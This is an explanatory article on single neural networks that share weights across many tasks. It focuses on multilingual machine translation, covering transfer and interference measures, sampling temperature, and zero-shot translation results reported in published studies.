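# Single generalist networks: what happens when one set of weights serves many languages, modalities and tasks

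## What does it mean for one network to share its weights across tasks?

A generalist network is a single neural network that does many different jobs with one set of learned numbers, called weights. The usual alternative is a specialist, which is trained on one task or domain, such as English-to-Spanish translation or Atari games. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described an early generalist that translated up to twelve language pairs. Six years later, Gato, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, used one set of weights to caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Researchers often ask whether a task gains or loses by sharing a network with others. The answer matters most for tasks with little or no data of their own.

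### Weights, loss, tokens and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding them in a fixed pattern. The multipliers are its weights, or parameters. A small vision network may have a few million of them, while GPT-3, the OpenAI language model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), has 175 billion. The number of weights is a rough measure of capacity, meaning how much a network can learn.

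Weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. For networks that write text, the loss on one step is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct next token. The loss is zero when $p$ is 1 and about 2 when $p$ is 0.135.

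A token is one unit of the sequence that a network reads or writes. It can be a piece of a word, a patch of an image, or a motor command rounded to one of a fixed set of values. Once engineers have turned two kinds of data into tokens, one network can train on both.

Most of today's generalists are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first swaps each token for a vector, a learned list of numbers (512 of them in the basic version). A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the main work in each layer is an operation called attention. Each position computes a query vector, and every position it may look at supplies a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value flows in:

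$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, and the softmax function turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. This lets the vector for "bank" take in information from "river" ten words earlier. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The network does the same arithmetic whatever the tokens represent.

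### Same design, different weights

Using the transformer architecture for several tasks does not by itself produce a generalist network, because each task can have its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues trained separate weights for translating English to German, translating English to French, and parsing English sentences into grammatical trees, so nothing the French model learned was available to the German one.

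In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) emphasize the difference between sharing a design across tasks and sharing weights. In much of the earlier work on games and control, researchers kept the design and training settings fixed but trained new weights for each task. Their network, Gato, uses one set of weights for all 604 of its tasks. Success on every task is evidence that a design is general, but training on one task can change performance on another only if the two share weights.

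When one set of weights serves several tasks, the input has to show which task to perform. An English sentence, for example, could need translating into Spanish or Japanese. Johnson and colleagues put one extra token in front of the sentence to mark the target language, and left the rest of the design unchanged. A written instruction can specify the task more flexibly. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) recasts 62 text datasets as instructions, with ten hand-written phrasings for each dataset. The input can also contain worked examples, such as a few dozen English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence to translate. Gato also needs the input to identify the task, because two of its tasks can involve the same robot body and the same kind of camera image. Its input usually begins with a recording of a successful attempt at the desired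 task.

### Why share at all

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) is the classic statement of the idea. It compares four small networks, each trained on its own task from the same inputs, with a single network that has four outputs, all fed by the same hidden layer (the intermediate values between input and output). In the single network, errors on every task adjust the same hidden layer, so a feature that develops there for one task is available to the others.

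Caruana tested weight sharing on images of a simulated road, each shrunk to a strip of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction, and the eight side tasks included locating the road's edges. Trained on the same images, the shared network had a steering error 15.9% lower than that of the best single-task network and 27.7% lower than the single-task average. The advantage disappeared when Caruana randomly shuffled the side-task answers among the images, which kept the extra outputs but broke their connection to the images. So on this problem the gain came from related information, not from having more outputs. Sharing didn't help every task. When a network predicted what a robot would sense at several distances ahead, sharing cut the error at 8 meters by 10.9% but raised it at 1 meter by 2.7%, an increase small enough to be chance.

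Caruana wanted to improve accuracy and explicitly set aside how much computing it took. For Google, a large part of the appeal was that one shared model takes much less computing and work to train and maintain than many separate ones. Its translation service covered over 100 languages in 2016, so a separate model for every ordered pair would have meant about $100^2$, or ten thousand, models. Translating only to and from English would still have taken more than 200.

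Sharing weights also appealed to researchers because it could help languages with little training data. If languages have structure in common, a shared network can learn that structure from the large datasets and apply it to the small ones. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained one model on 103 languages, using web data that ranged from 35,000 sentence pairs for the language pair with the least data to 2 billion for the one with the most. The worry is that translation gets worse for the languages with more data, because all the languages must share a fixed number of parameters.

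A shared model can fulfill one of these hopes but not the other. If it is slightly worse than ten thousand specialists, it may still be the sensible choice to deploy, even though it fails by Caruana's standard.

### Measuring transfer and interference

Transfer is an improvement on one task caused by training on others. Interference, which many papers call negative transfer, is a worsening with the same cause. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, put both on one scale. They train a specialist on the task alone and a shared model on that task plus others, measure both losses on the same test data, and compute

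$$I=\frac{L_{\text{specialist}}-L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{specialist}}}$$

Suppose the specialist's loss is 2.00 and the shared model's is 1.90. Then $I = 0.10/2.00 = 0.05$, or +5%, which is transfer. A shared model with a loss of 2.10 would score −5%, which is interference. The drop from 2.00 to 1.90 raises the (geometric) average probability of the correct token from about 13.5% to 15.0%, but it does not mean that the translations are 5% better. The comparison also requires both models to split the text into the same tokens, since otherwise their losses per token measure different things.

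### Which specialist?

$L_{\text{specialist}}$ is the awkward part of the formula because there are several reasonable ways to build the specialist, and the choice can change the sign of the result.

Size is the clearest case. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on about 4 million images of building interiors to do up to five jobs, such as estimating depth and finding edges. Their four-task networks had on average 10.69% higher total loss than four specialists of the same size. But four such specialists need about four times the computation. Against four quarter-size specialists, the same shared networks came out 4.86% better. (Size here means multiplications and additions per image, which is related to the number of parameters but isn't the same thing.)

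| Tasks in the shared network | Against specialists of the same size each | Against specialists of the same size in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

Which column to use depends on the application. The right-hand column is more useful to someone who has to fit all the tasks onto one chip in a car, and the left-hand column to someone who needs the best possible depth estimate regardless of the resources required.

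Standley and colleagues also found evidence against the hope that sharing weights helps tasks with little data. With a larger network, pairing two tasks gave an average gain of 13.54% over half-size specialists. When they kept only 5% of the images, the gain shrank to 2.6%, and most tasks did worse in a pair than alone. This may be weaker evidence about Gujarati than it seems, because every image in their data carried the answers for all the tasks. Cutting the images therefore left every task short of data, with no data-rich task to learn from.

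Translation researchers often give the shared model and each specialist the same number of parameters. Johnson and colleagues did this in their first experiments and said it was probably unfair to the shared model, which has to divide its parameters among all its language pairs. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), which studies networks that predict how Atari games will unfold, in effect calls a higher error "inevitable" when one network covers 26 games with only as many parameters as a single-game network. That is too strong as a general rule, because Shaham and colleagues found that a shared model with about 700 million parameters could beat its English-to-Spanish specialist by more than 10% when the other languages supplied 32 times as much data as Spanish did.

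Whether sharing weights hurts performance can also depend on the data. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, loss on the other languages began to rise once English passed about 40%. When they fixed the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the mix without harming them. So the harm in the first set-up arose because English had displaced text in the other languages. The second set-up also required more training, up to 225 billion tokens.

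Two models can therefore be matched on data but differ in compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) defines a transfer score that shows the difference. They train a model on one language for 42 billion tokens, then measure how many tokens a model of the same size needs to reach the same loss when half its training text is in a second language. The score is zero at 84 billion tokens, when the two-language model has read as much of the target language as the one-language model. Suppose it needs only 63 billion. It has then read 31.5 billion tokens of the target language, a quarter less than the one-language model, and its score is $(84-63)/42=+0.5$, which is clear transfer. But it has also trained on 50% more tokens in total, which takes more compute. Sharing the model therefore makes sense if text in the target language is scarce,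 but not if compute is.

Comparisons between shared and specialist networks also depend on how well each is tuned. Caruana tried four sizes for the steering specialists but left the shared network's size untuned, which makes the shared network's win more convincing. Arivazhagan and colleagues adjusted their specialists' training settings to the amount of data in each language pair. Shared networks can be poorly tuned too, and Shaham and colleagues suspect that this explains some earlier reports of severe interference.

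### What counts as new

Claims that a generalist network can handle "new" tasks cover at least three situations. In the mildest, the task is rare in the training data. The data Shaham and colleagues used contain 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati and nearly 52 million for Czech, so the network trains on Gujarati, but not much.

A task can also combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Google's translator was trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and could then translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. This works only if the training data included the first language as a source and the second as a target.

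Finally, the task may be missing from training altogether. Researchers create this situation by holding tasks out. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* groups 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and withholds a whole cluster at a time, so that the instruction training includes no close relative of the test task. Reed and colleagues held out four tasks from Gato's training, including the Atari game Boxing. Even then, a task's absence is a matter of degree, since Gato had trained on many other Atari games.

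Whether the weights change for a new task matters just as much. In zero-shot use, the weights stay fixed and the network has had no training examples of the task. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the network further on a small set of data for that task. Reed and colleagues wanted to adapt Gato to its held-out tasks by putting demonstrations in its input, but the input could hold only 1,024 tokens, too few for an informative demonstration, so they fine-tuned it instead. Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights, in effect a specialist network that started from the shared weights. If it succeeds, it shows that the shared weights were a good starting point, which is a weaker finding than that they could already do the task.

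Researchers use "zero-shot" in different senses. Johnson and colleagues mean that the training data held no examples of the language pair. Brown and colleagues mean that the input holds an instruction but no worked examples, whatever the training text contained. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no worked examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, all with the same weights. The 64.3% is zero-shot in Brown and colleagues' sense. It would be zero-shot in the stricter sense only if GPT-3's training text had contained no trivia questions, which is hard to believe because much of that text came from the web.

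## How does one model translate many languages, and which of them gain?

Much of the best evidence on weight sharing comes from machine translation, because researchers who built multilingual systems often trained specialist models on the same sentences for comparison. The main experiments date from 2015 to 2022, before large language models took over some translation work.

In a neural translation system, an encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using attention to draw on those vectors. When a system handles several languages, its designer has to decide which of these parts the languages should share.

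### Separate encoders and decoders

In *Multi-Task Learning for Multiple Language Translation*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2015) trained one network to translate English into Spanish, French, Portuguese and Dutch. The four languages shared only the encoder, which processed the English sentence, and each had its own decoder and attention mechanism. The training data was about two million sentence pairs per language from the European Parliament. The network beat the specialist model for each language by 0.48 to 1.38 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference.

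They then cut Dutch and Portuguese to 300,000 sentence pairs each, and the shared network still scored more than a point higher than the specialists on both. Its word vectors suggest that it benefited from the Spanish and French data, which gave its encoder about four million more English sentences from which to learn how English words are related. The words closest to "crime" were "terrorism", "criminal" and "homelessness" in the shared network, but "care", "remember" and "three" in the specialist trained only on the reduced Portuguese data.

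A single encoder is enough only when every source sentence is in the same language, so Firat, Cho and Bengio (2016), in *Multi-Way, Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with a Shared Attention Mechanism*, gave each source language its own encoder and each target language its own decoder. Attention links words in the translation to words in the source, and this alignment depends on both languages, so it wasn't clear that one attention mechanism could serve every pair. But if each pair had its own, the number of mechanisms would grow with the square of the number of languages. Firat and colleagues showed that one mechanism could serve all ten of their directions, between English and each of French, Czech, German, Russian and Finnish.

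With the full training data, their network beat the specialists in all five directions into English, by 0.12 to 1.00 BLEU, but lost to them in all five directions out of English, by 0.15 to 1.82. Sharing helped more when data were scarce. In a separate German-to-English experiment, the gain was half a point with 1.68 million pairs and three points (from 13.20 to 16.26) with 210,000 pairs.

The design was still cumbersome. Every new language needed its own encoder or decoder, and the network for these six languages was already too big to train on a single graphics processor.

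### One network for every pair

Johnson and colleagues removed the last separate parts. They used Google's existing network for single language pairs and changed only the data. The network was an eight-layer recurrent network (an older design that processes a sentence one token at a time) with 255 million parameters.

Each training example was an ordinary sentence and its translation, plus a token for the target language. Nothing marked the source language, so the network had to infer it from the words. Words with different meanings can be spelled the same in two languages, but Johnson and colleagues found that context almost always resolved the ambiguity. Leaving the source language unmarked also let the network handle sentences that mix languages.

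All the languages used one vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. An algorithm builds such a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging pieces that often occur together, so a common word becomes one piece and a rare word several. Languages that share pieces also share the vectors for them. Even Korean and Japanese share many pieces, because numbers, dates, names and web addresses often use the same characters in both.

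*Toward Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Universal Encoder and Decoder* (Ha, Niehues and Waibel, 2016) proposed nearly the same design at almost the same time, but attached a language label to every word. German "Projektion" and English "projection" therefore started as unrelated vocabulary entries, and the network had to learn from the translations that they mean the same thing.

A shared vocabulary suits some combinations of languages better than others. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) argues that Chinese and English share few pieces, so the designer must choose between a very large vocabulary, which slows the network down, and a smaller one, which lowers quality. The problem grows with the number of scripts. Arivazhagan and colleagues needed about 12,000 entries just for the single characters in their 103 languages. When they doubled the vocabulary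 from 32,000 to 64,000, translation into English from the 25 languages with the least data improved from 26.18 to 26.96 BLEU, while translation from English into those languages got very slightly worse.

Finally, Johnson and colleagues changed the order of the training examples. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, a small group of examples. Dong and colleagues ran 1,000 batches of one language pair before moving on to the next, and Firat and colleagues cycled through the pairs one at a time. Johnson and colleagues mixed the pairs within each batch, a simple guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what the network learned for an earlier one.

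### Two pairs, then twelve

Johnson and colleagues first trained networks on small combinations of languages, giving each network as many parameters as a single specialist. One network translated French and German into English, and another translated English into French and German. They trained two versions of each, one on the original data and one with the smaller German dataset oversampled, or repeated until it matched the size of the French one.

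| Direction | Specialist | Shared, data as they stood | Shared, German oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 35.50 | 36.77 | 35.73 |
| German to English | 30.43 | 30.54 | 30.59 |
| English to French | 38.95 | 38.16 | 36.84 |
| English to German | 24.67 | 22.61 | 24.97 |

Sharing a model improved all four results for translation into English, though only one gain, 1.27 points for French, is large enough to take very seriously. For translation from English, the result depended on the sampling. French lost 2.11 points and German gained 0.30 with oversampling, while German lost 2.06 and French lost 0.79 without it. Similar experiments on Google's own data, which were 100 to 1,000 times larger, gave gains of up to 0.90 points, and no translation direction lost more than 0.17.

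They then trained one network to translate Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, German and French to and from English, which makes twelve directions. The twelve specialists had 3 billion parameters in total. Compared with them, a shared network with 255 million parameters scored on average 5.6% lower in BLEU, and one with 650 million scored 2.5% lower. Training the shared model took about a twelfth of the computing used to train the specialists.

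The extra parameters helped translation into English more than translation out of it. On average across the published scores, the smallest shared network scored 1.8 BLEU below the specialists into English and 1.6 below out of it. The largest scored only 0.4 below into English but still 1.1 below out of it. English to Korean did not improve.

### Languages with very little data

All twelve of those directions had plenty of data, so the experiment did not test whether sharing a model helps languages with little data. Aharoni, Johnson and Firat (2019) tested this in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* by training a transformer on translated TED talks in 59 languages, with between 3,300 and 214,000 sentence pairs linking each language to English.

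With only 4,500 sentence pairs for Belarusian, a specialist scored 2.8 BLEU translating into English, which is close to useless, while the shared network scored 21.73. Slovak, with 61,000 pairs, rose from 24.0 to 29.54. For four languages with 167,000 pairs or more, the average rose only from 31.59 to 32.40, and one of them, Hebrew, lost about a point. Another team built the specialists for the smaller languages, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap, but 4,500 sentence pairs is very little data for learning to translate.

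Much of Belarusian's gain probably came from Russian, which had 208,000 pairs in the same mix. *A Survey on Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) notes that related languages often share a script, vocabulary, word order and grammar. Azerbaijani, which rose from 2.7 to 12.78, also had a relative with plenty of data, Turkish.

### Sampling temperature

The TED datasets were small enough that Aharoni and colleagues didn't oversample any of them. Arivazhagan and colleagues had to decide how often to sample each language, because they had 25 billion sentence pairs and the largest dataset was about 57,000 times the size of the smallest. If the network trains on the data in their original proportions, hardly any of its examples come from the smallest languages. Giving every language an equal share means repeating the smallest datasets many times and training less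 on languages with a lot of data, such as French.

Sampling temperature is a setting that allows anything in between. Let $D_l$ be the number of sentence pairs for language pair $l$, and $p_l = D_l/\sum_k D_k$ its share of the data. The probability that the next training example comes from that pair is

$$q_l=\frac{p_l^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ each pair appears in proportion to its data, and as $T$ grows the shares approach equality.

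Suppose one language has 1,000,000 sentence pairs and another has 10,000. At $T=1$ the small one supplies about 1% of the examples. At $T=5$ the ratio between the two shrinks from 100 to $100^{1/5}\approx 2.5$, and the small language supplies $1/(1+2.5)$, or about 28%. After training on a million examples at this setting, the network has seen each sentence of the small language about 28 times, but at most 72% of the sentences of the large one. At $T=100$ the small language supplies about 49% of the examples.

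(Arivazhagan and colleagues print the exponent as $T$, which must be a slip, since they describe $T=100$ as almost equal sampling. With an exponent of 5, the small language in the example would supply one training sentence in ten billion. Shaham and colleagues give it as $1/T$.)

The sampling temperature $T$ can determine whether sharing a network helps languages with little data. From English into the 25 languages with the least data, specialists averaged 11.72 BLEU. Shared networks of the same design averaged 6.24 when trained at $T=1$, 12.75 at $T=5$ and 12.87 at $T=100$. For the 25 languages with the most data, specialists averaged 29.34, and the shared networks' average fell as $T$ rose, from 28.63 to 28.03 and then 27.20. Arivazhagan and colleagues chose $T=5$, which kept nearly all the benefit for the languages with the least data and lowered scores for those with the most data less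 than $T=100$ did.

### 103 languages

Their main comparison used a transformer with about 400 million parameters, roughly the size of one of their larger specialists. It translated 102 languages to and from English, 204 directions in all. They also trained two networks of the same design, one to translate only into English and the other only out of it.

| | 25 languages with most data | 52 in between | 25 with least data |
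|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | |
| Specialists | 37.61 | 31.41 | 21.63 |
| Shared, all directions | 33.85 | 30.25 | 26.96 |
| Shared, into English only | 36.61 | 33.66 | 30.56 |
| **Out of English** | | | |
| Specialists | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| Shared, all directions | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| Shared, out of English only | 28.75 | 17.32 | 12.98 |

For translation into English, the languages with the least data gained 5.3 points from the network that translated both into and out of English, and 8.9 from the one that translated only into English. The languages with the most data lost 3.8 points with the first network and 1.0 with the second. The 52 languages in between lost a little with the first and gained 2.3 points with the second. Every group did better with the second network, so the two directions were interfering with each other.

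Whether this is a good trade depends on the use. A company whose users mostly translate French and German might reasonably reject it, because an average over languages gives a language with 35,000 sentence pairs the same weight as one with 2 billion. The specialists also learned only from translated sentences in their own pair. Training on text in a single language, which is easier to find than translations, might have improved the weakest of them, so 21.63 may not be the best that a small language could do without sharing.

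A larger network reduced the trade-off. When translating from English, a shared model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers each in its encoder and decoder scored 29.46 on the languages with the most data, level with the specialists, and 12.52 on those with the least. A wider network with the same number of parameters but half the layers scored 28.36 and 11.14. Both were over three times the size of a large specialist, but far smaller than all 204 specialists combined.

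Uneven data only partly explains the loss on the larger languages. In a second experiment, Aharoni and colleagues gave nearly every language a million sentence pairs and trained five networks, each with 474 million parameters, on 5, 25, 50, 75 and 103 languages. On the eight translation directions all five networks shared, average BLEU fell with each increase in the number of languages, from 26.14 to 23.41.

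A shared network also has to stop training at one point for all its languages, even though they can peak at different times, while a specialist can stop when its own language peaks. In one network with 103 languages, German to English scored 38.07 at its peak but had fallen to 35.05 by the point that was best for the whole mix.

### Why translation into English gains more

In the results for 103 languages, those with the least data gained five to nine BLEU points when translated into English, but only about one point when translated from English. BLEU scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable, partly because the score depends on how a language forms its words. But the difference is just as clear in percentages, with gains of 25% to 41% into English and 9% to 11% out of it.

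When the model translates all 102 languages into English, every sentence pair trains the decoder to write good English. For a language with little data, the model then only needs to learn how to put sentences into a form that this decoder can use. When the model translates out of English, every sentence pair trains it to read English, but each language needs its own words and grammar, and often its own script, in the output. Arivazhagan and colleagues describe translation into English as one task with many kinds of input, and translation out of English as many tasks. They suggest that networks transfer more readily across inputs than across tasks.

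The gain could come simply from training the decoder on more English text, which one could supply without any translations. Firat and colleagues tested this by adding to the specialist a language model trained on the English side of the other language pairs. With 210,000 German-to-English pairs, the specialist scored 13.20 alone and 13.88 with the language model, while the shared network scored 16.26. The extra text therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the gain, although a better way of using it might have achieved more.

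Sharing only the encoder that reads English can also help. Dong and colleagues did this, and translation improved into all four of their target languages. But those languages were all Western European and each had its own decoder, which is a much easier case than 102 languages sharing one.

The TED talks are an exception to the pattern. For the four languages with at least 167,000 pairs, a network that translated only out of English beat the specialists by five points on average (27.68 against 22.56), while one that translated only into English lost to them by two (29.35 against 31.59). Aharoni and colleagues attribute the loss to repetition. The data contain translations of many of the same English sentences into dozens of languages, so the into-English network was trained to produce the same sentences repeatedly and began to memorize them. Its scores on training sentences kept rising while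 its scores on new ones fell. Adding the out-of-English directions to its training fixed this problem.

In their larger dataset, where the English sentences varied more, the network that translated only into English did better than the one that translated in both directions, as it did for Arivazhagan and colleagues. The advantage of a common output language seems to depend on having many different sentences in that language. Adding languages in that dataset also hurt translation out of English more than translation into it. As the number of languages grew from 5 to 103, average BLEU fell by 14% out of English and by 8% into English.

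### Two hundred languages

Translation out of English, the weaker direction, matters a great deal to speakers of small languages. Nearly two thirds of websites are in English, according to *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), and someone who reads only Igbo needs them translated. Meta's project began with interviews with 44 speakers of languages that had fewer than a million publicly available translated sentences. It produced a network that translates directly between any two of 202 languages, 40,602 directions in all.

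The largest version has 54.5 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes this design, called a mixture of experts. In a quarter of the transformer's layers, a set of alternative networks, the experts, replaces the small network that processes each position. Another small network picks at most two experts for each token. It is trained along with the rest of the model, so languages can share some weights and have others that are largely their own.

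The pattern of expert use that emerged fits the explanation for the advantage of translating into English. The last encoder layers used much the same experts whatever the source language. The last decoder layers used different experts for different target languages, but similar ones for languages from the same family. The result resembled part of the older design, with a common encoder and partly separate decoders, though nobody had assigned the experts to languages.

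The main result was an average score 44% higher than that of the best earlier system, 24.0 against 16.7 on a variant of BLEU, over about 10,000 translation directions. This gain doesn't measure transfer between languages, because the earlier system was also a shared model, and it mixes the effect of the network with that of the data. Costa-jussà and colleagues had searched the web for sentences that were probably translations of each other and found 1.1 billion new pairs in 148 languages. Adding these pairs and machine translations of ordinary text raised scores for translation from the smallest languages into English by 12.5 points on chrF++, a 100-point score based mainly on overlapping strings of characters. In a sample of 55 directions, professional evaluators gave the translations an average of 4.26 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

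Even at this size, training changes that helped languages with little data hurt those with a lot. The network tended to memorize the smallest datasets, so Costa-jussà and colleagues added those languages late in training and randomly switched off some of the experts' output. For languages with fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs, these changes raised the chrF++ score from 52.5 to 56.4 into English and from 39.0 to 41.2 out of English. For languages with at least a million pairs, they lowered it from 64.0 to 61.4 into English and from 54.3 to 52.9 out of English.

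## Can a shared model translate pairs and languages it has hardly or never seen?

Most translated text has English on one side. For Hindi and Finnish, for example, there are usually Hindi–English and Finnish–English sentence pairs to train on, but few Hindi–Finnish pairs. The usual solution is bridging, also called pivoting, which translates the Hindi into English and then the English into Finnish. Bridging takes twice as long, mistakes in the first step carry over into the second, and distinctions that English doesn't make can be lost. A model that shares its weights across all three languages might skip the English step, even if it never trained on Hindi–Finnish pairs.

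### Portuguese to Spanish without examples

Johnson and colleagues tried this kind of zero-shot translation from Portuguese to Spanish. They trained one shared model only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and another of the same size on both pairs in both directions.

| System | BLEU, Portuguese to Spanish |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, model with two directions | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, model with four directions | 24.75 |
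| Bridged through English with two specialists | 30.91 |
| Specialist with Portuguese–Spanish training data | 31.50 |
| Four-direction model after a little direct training | 31.77 |

Johnson and colleagues had expected zero-shot translation not to work at all, so a score above 20 surprised them, though bridging still scored six points higher. The three-point gap between the zero-shot models seems odd at first, because the extra directions taught the model to read Spanish and write Portuguese, the reverse of what the test required. The researchers took the gain as a sign that the network represents the languages in a common form.

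The last row is probably the most useful in practice. The shared model matched the specialist with about a tenth of the specialist's direct data, though the result is no longer zero-shot.

Portuguese and Spanish are closely related. For a more distant pair, Spanish to Japanese, the twelve-direction model scored 9.14 zero-shot and 18.00 when bridged. Zero-shot translation between related languages can also be poor. A model trained on Russian and Ukrainian only in pairs with English scored just 16.73 from Ukrainian to Russian. Further training on direct pairs, about 3% as long as the original training, raised that to 29.92 and changed the scores to and from English by at most 0.3.

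### The "interlingua" plots

An interlingua is a language-neutral representation of meaning, an old idea in machine translation. To look for one in a shared model, Johnson and colleagues examined its context vectors, the blends of encoder output that attention passes to the decoder at each step. They took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean and had the model translate them in all six directions, including Japanese to Korean and Korean to Japanese, which it had never trained on. This produced 9,978 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which they reduced to three dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighboring vectors close together.

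The points clustered by meaning. For example, the vectors for a sentence about the height of the stratosphere fell in one cluster, whichever of the three languages it was in.

The plot for the two-direction Portuguese model was messier, with many zero-shot translations in a large region of their own, away from the trained directions. These translations tended to be worse. Across sentences, the correlation between a translation's BLEU score and its distance from the matching trained translation was −0.42, so distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in BLEU, a modest share. The plots support a partly shared representation in some models but don't establish a universal one, and t-SNE can make clusters look more separate than they are.

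If a network develops a common representation, adding more languages might strengthen it, because the network has less room to store each language separately. Arivazhagan and colleagues compared a model for 10 languages with one for 102, both trained only on sentence pairs that included English.

| Zero-shot direction | 10 languages | 102 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian to Russian | 36.28 | 50.26 |
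| Yiddish to German | 8.97 | 20.00 |
| German to French | 11.15 | 14.24 |
| Russian to Finnish | 6.02 | 9.06 |
| Hindi to Finnish | 2.98 | 8.76 |
| French to Chinese | 15.07 | 11.83 |

Five of the six directions improved and French to Chinese got worse. The same increase in languages lowered scores on the directions that the models had trained on. Arivazhagan and colleagues suggest that crowding more languages into one network pushes it toward solutions that work across languages. Six directions is a small sample, though, and a score of 9 is too low for the translations to be usable. The low score for German to French is the most informative, because a lack of data can't explain it when both languages had enormous amounts.

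### Output in the wrong language

In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on 39 million English–French and 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, but no German–French pairs. The model translated between German and French less well directly (zero-shot) than through English. From German to French it scored 17.00 BLEU directly and 26.25 through English. From French to German it scored 11.84 and 20.18.

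Much of the output was in the wrong language. When the researchers asked the model to translate German sentences into French, 60% came out in French, 25% stayed in German and 14% came out in English. From French into German, only 54% came out in German.

The likely cause is that every German sentence in the training data was paired with an English translation, so the German input alone was enough to determine the output language. Training therefore did not require the network to learn to use the target-language token with German input, and changing the token at test time had only a partial effect.

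An experiment by Johnson and colleagues may explain why whole sentences come out in the wrong language. They gave a model a weighted mixture of the tokens for Japanese and Korean. The output rarely mixed the two languages, and usually switched from one to the other when the weights were about equal. They suggest that as a sentence grows, the decoder relies less on the token and more on the words it has already produced. If so, one wrong word at the start could determine the language of the rest.

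Output in the wrong language accounted for most of the gap. On sentences translated into the right language, bridging led by only 0.5 BLEU points in one direction and 2.7 in the other (the paper's text and its table disagree about which is which). This comparison somewhat favors zero-shot translation because it leaves out that method's worst failures.

### Making the encoder agree across languages

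One crude remedy is to limit what the network can memorize. Arivazhagan and colleagues tripled dropout, the share of the network's internal values switched off at random during training. The German-to-French score rose from 17.00 to 21.57, but scores for every trained direction fell by 2.5 to 3 points.

Their better remedy was to add a term to the loss that rewards the encoder for treating a sentence and its translation alike:

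$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1-\cos(e(x),e(y))\bigr)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a sentence and its translation, one of them always in English. The encoder produces one vector per token, and $e(x)$ takes the maximum of each entry over all tokens, so sentences of different lengths give vectors of the same size. When the two vectors point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the extra term is zero. $\lambda$ sets how much weight this term gets relative to translation quality.

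The decoder has learned to turn encoded English into French. If encoded German resembles encoded English, the decoder can turn that into French too. English still links the two languages, but it does so inside the network, so translation doesn't need a second pass.

After a few thousand updates, German to French reached 25.85 and French to German 20.18, nearly matching bridging. The trained directions got no worse, and the model stopped writing in the wrong language. On TED talks in five languages, where the original model already wrote in the right language, the same method closed a gap of one point. So agreement between encodings seems to matter for translation quality as well as for picking the language.

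Matching bridging is a modest goal, though. The same researchers also trained specialists for German and French on pairs they made by machine-translating the English half of their data. These specialists scored 29.04 and 21.66, better than either bridging or the aligned model. The drawback is that a hundred languages would need synthetic data for 9,900 directions.

It isn't obvious that a model should share everything in order to do well on unseen pairs. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation on Language-specific Encoders-Decoders*, gave each language its own vocabulary, its own decoder and the bottom three layers of its own encoder, and shared only the top six encoder layers. They also trained the network to restore sentences after deleting, masking and shuffling some of the words. These are the average zero-shot scores among the languages in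 each row:

| Languages | Fully shared | Partly shared | Bridged through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, French, Spanish | 27.33 | 31.18 | 29.88 |
| Arabic, Russian, Chinese | 27.97 | 31.96 | 34.18 |

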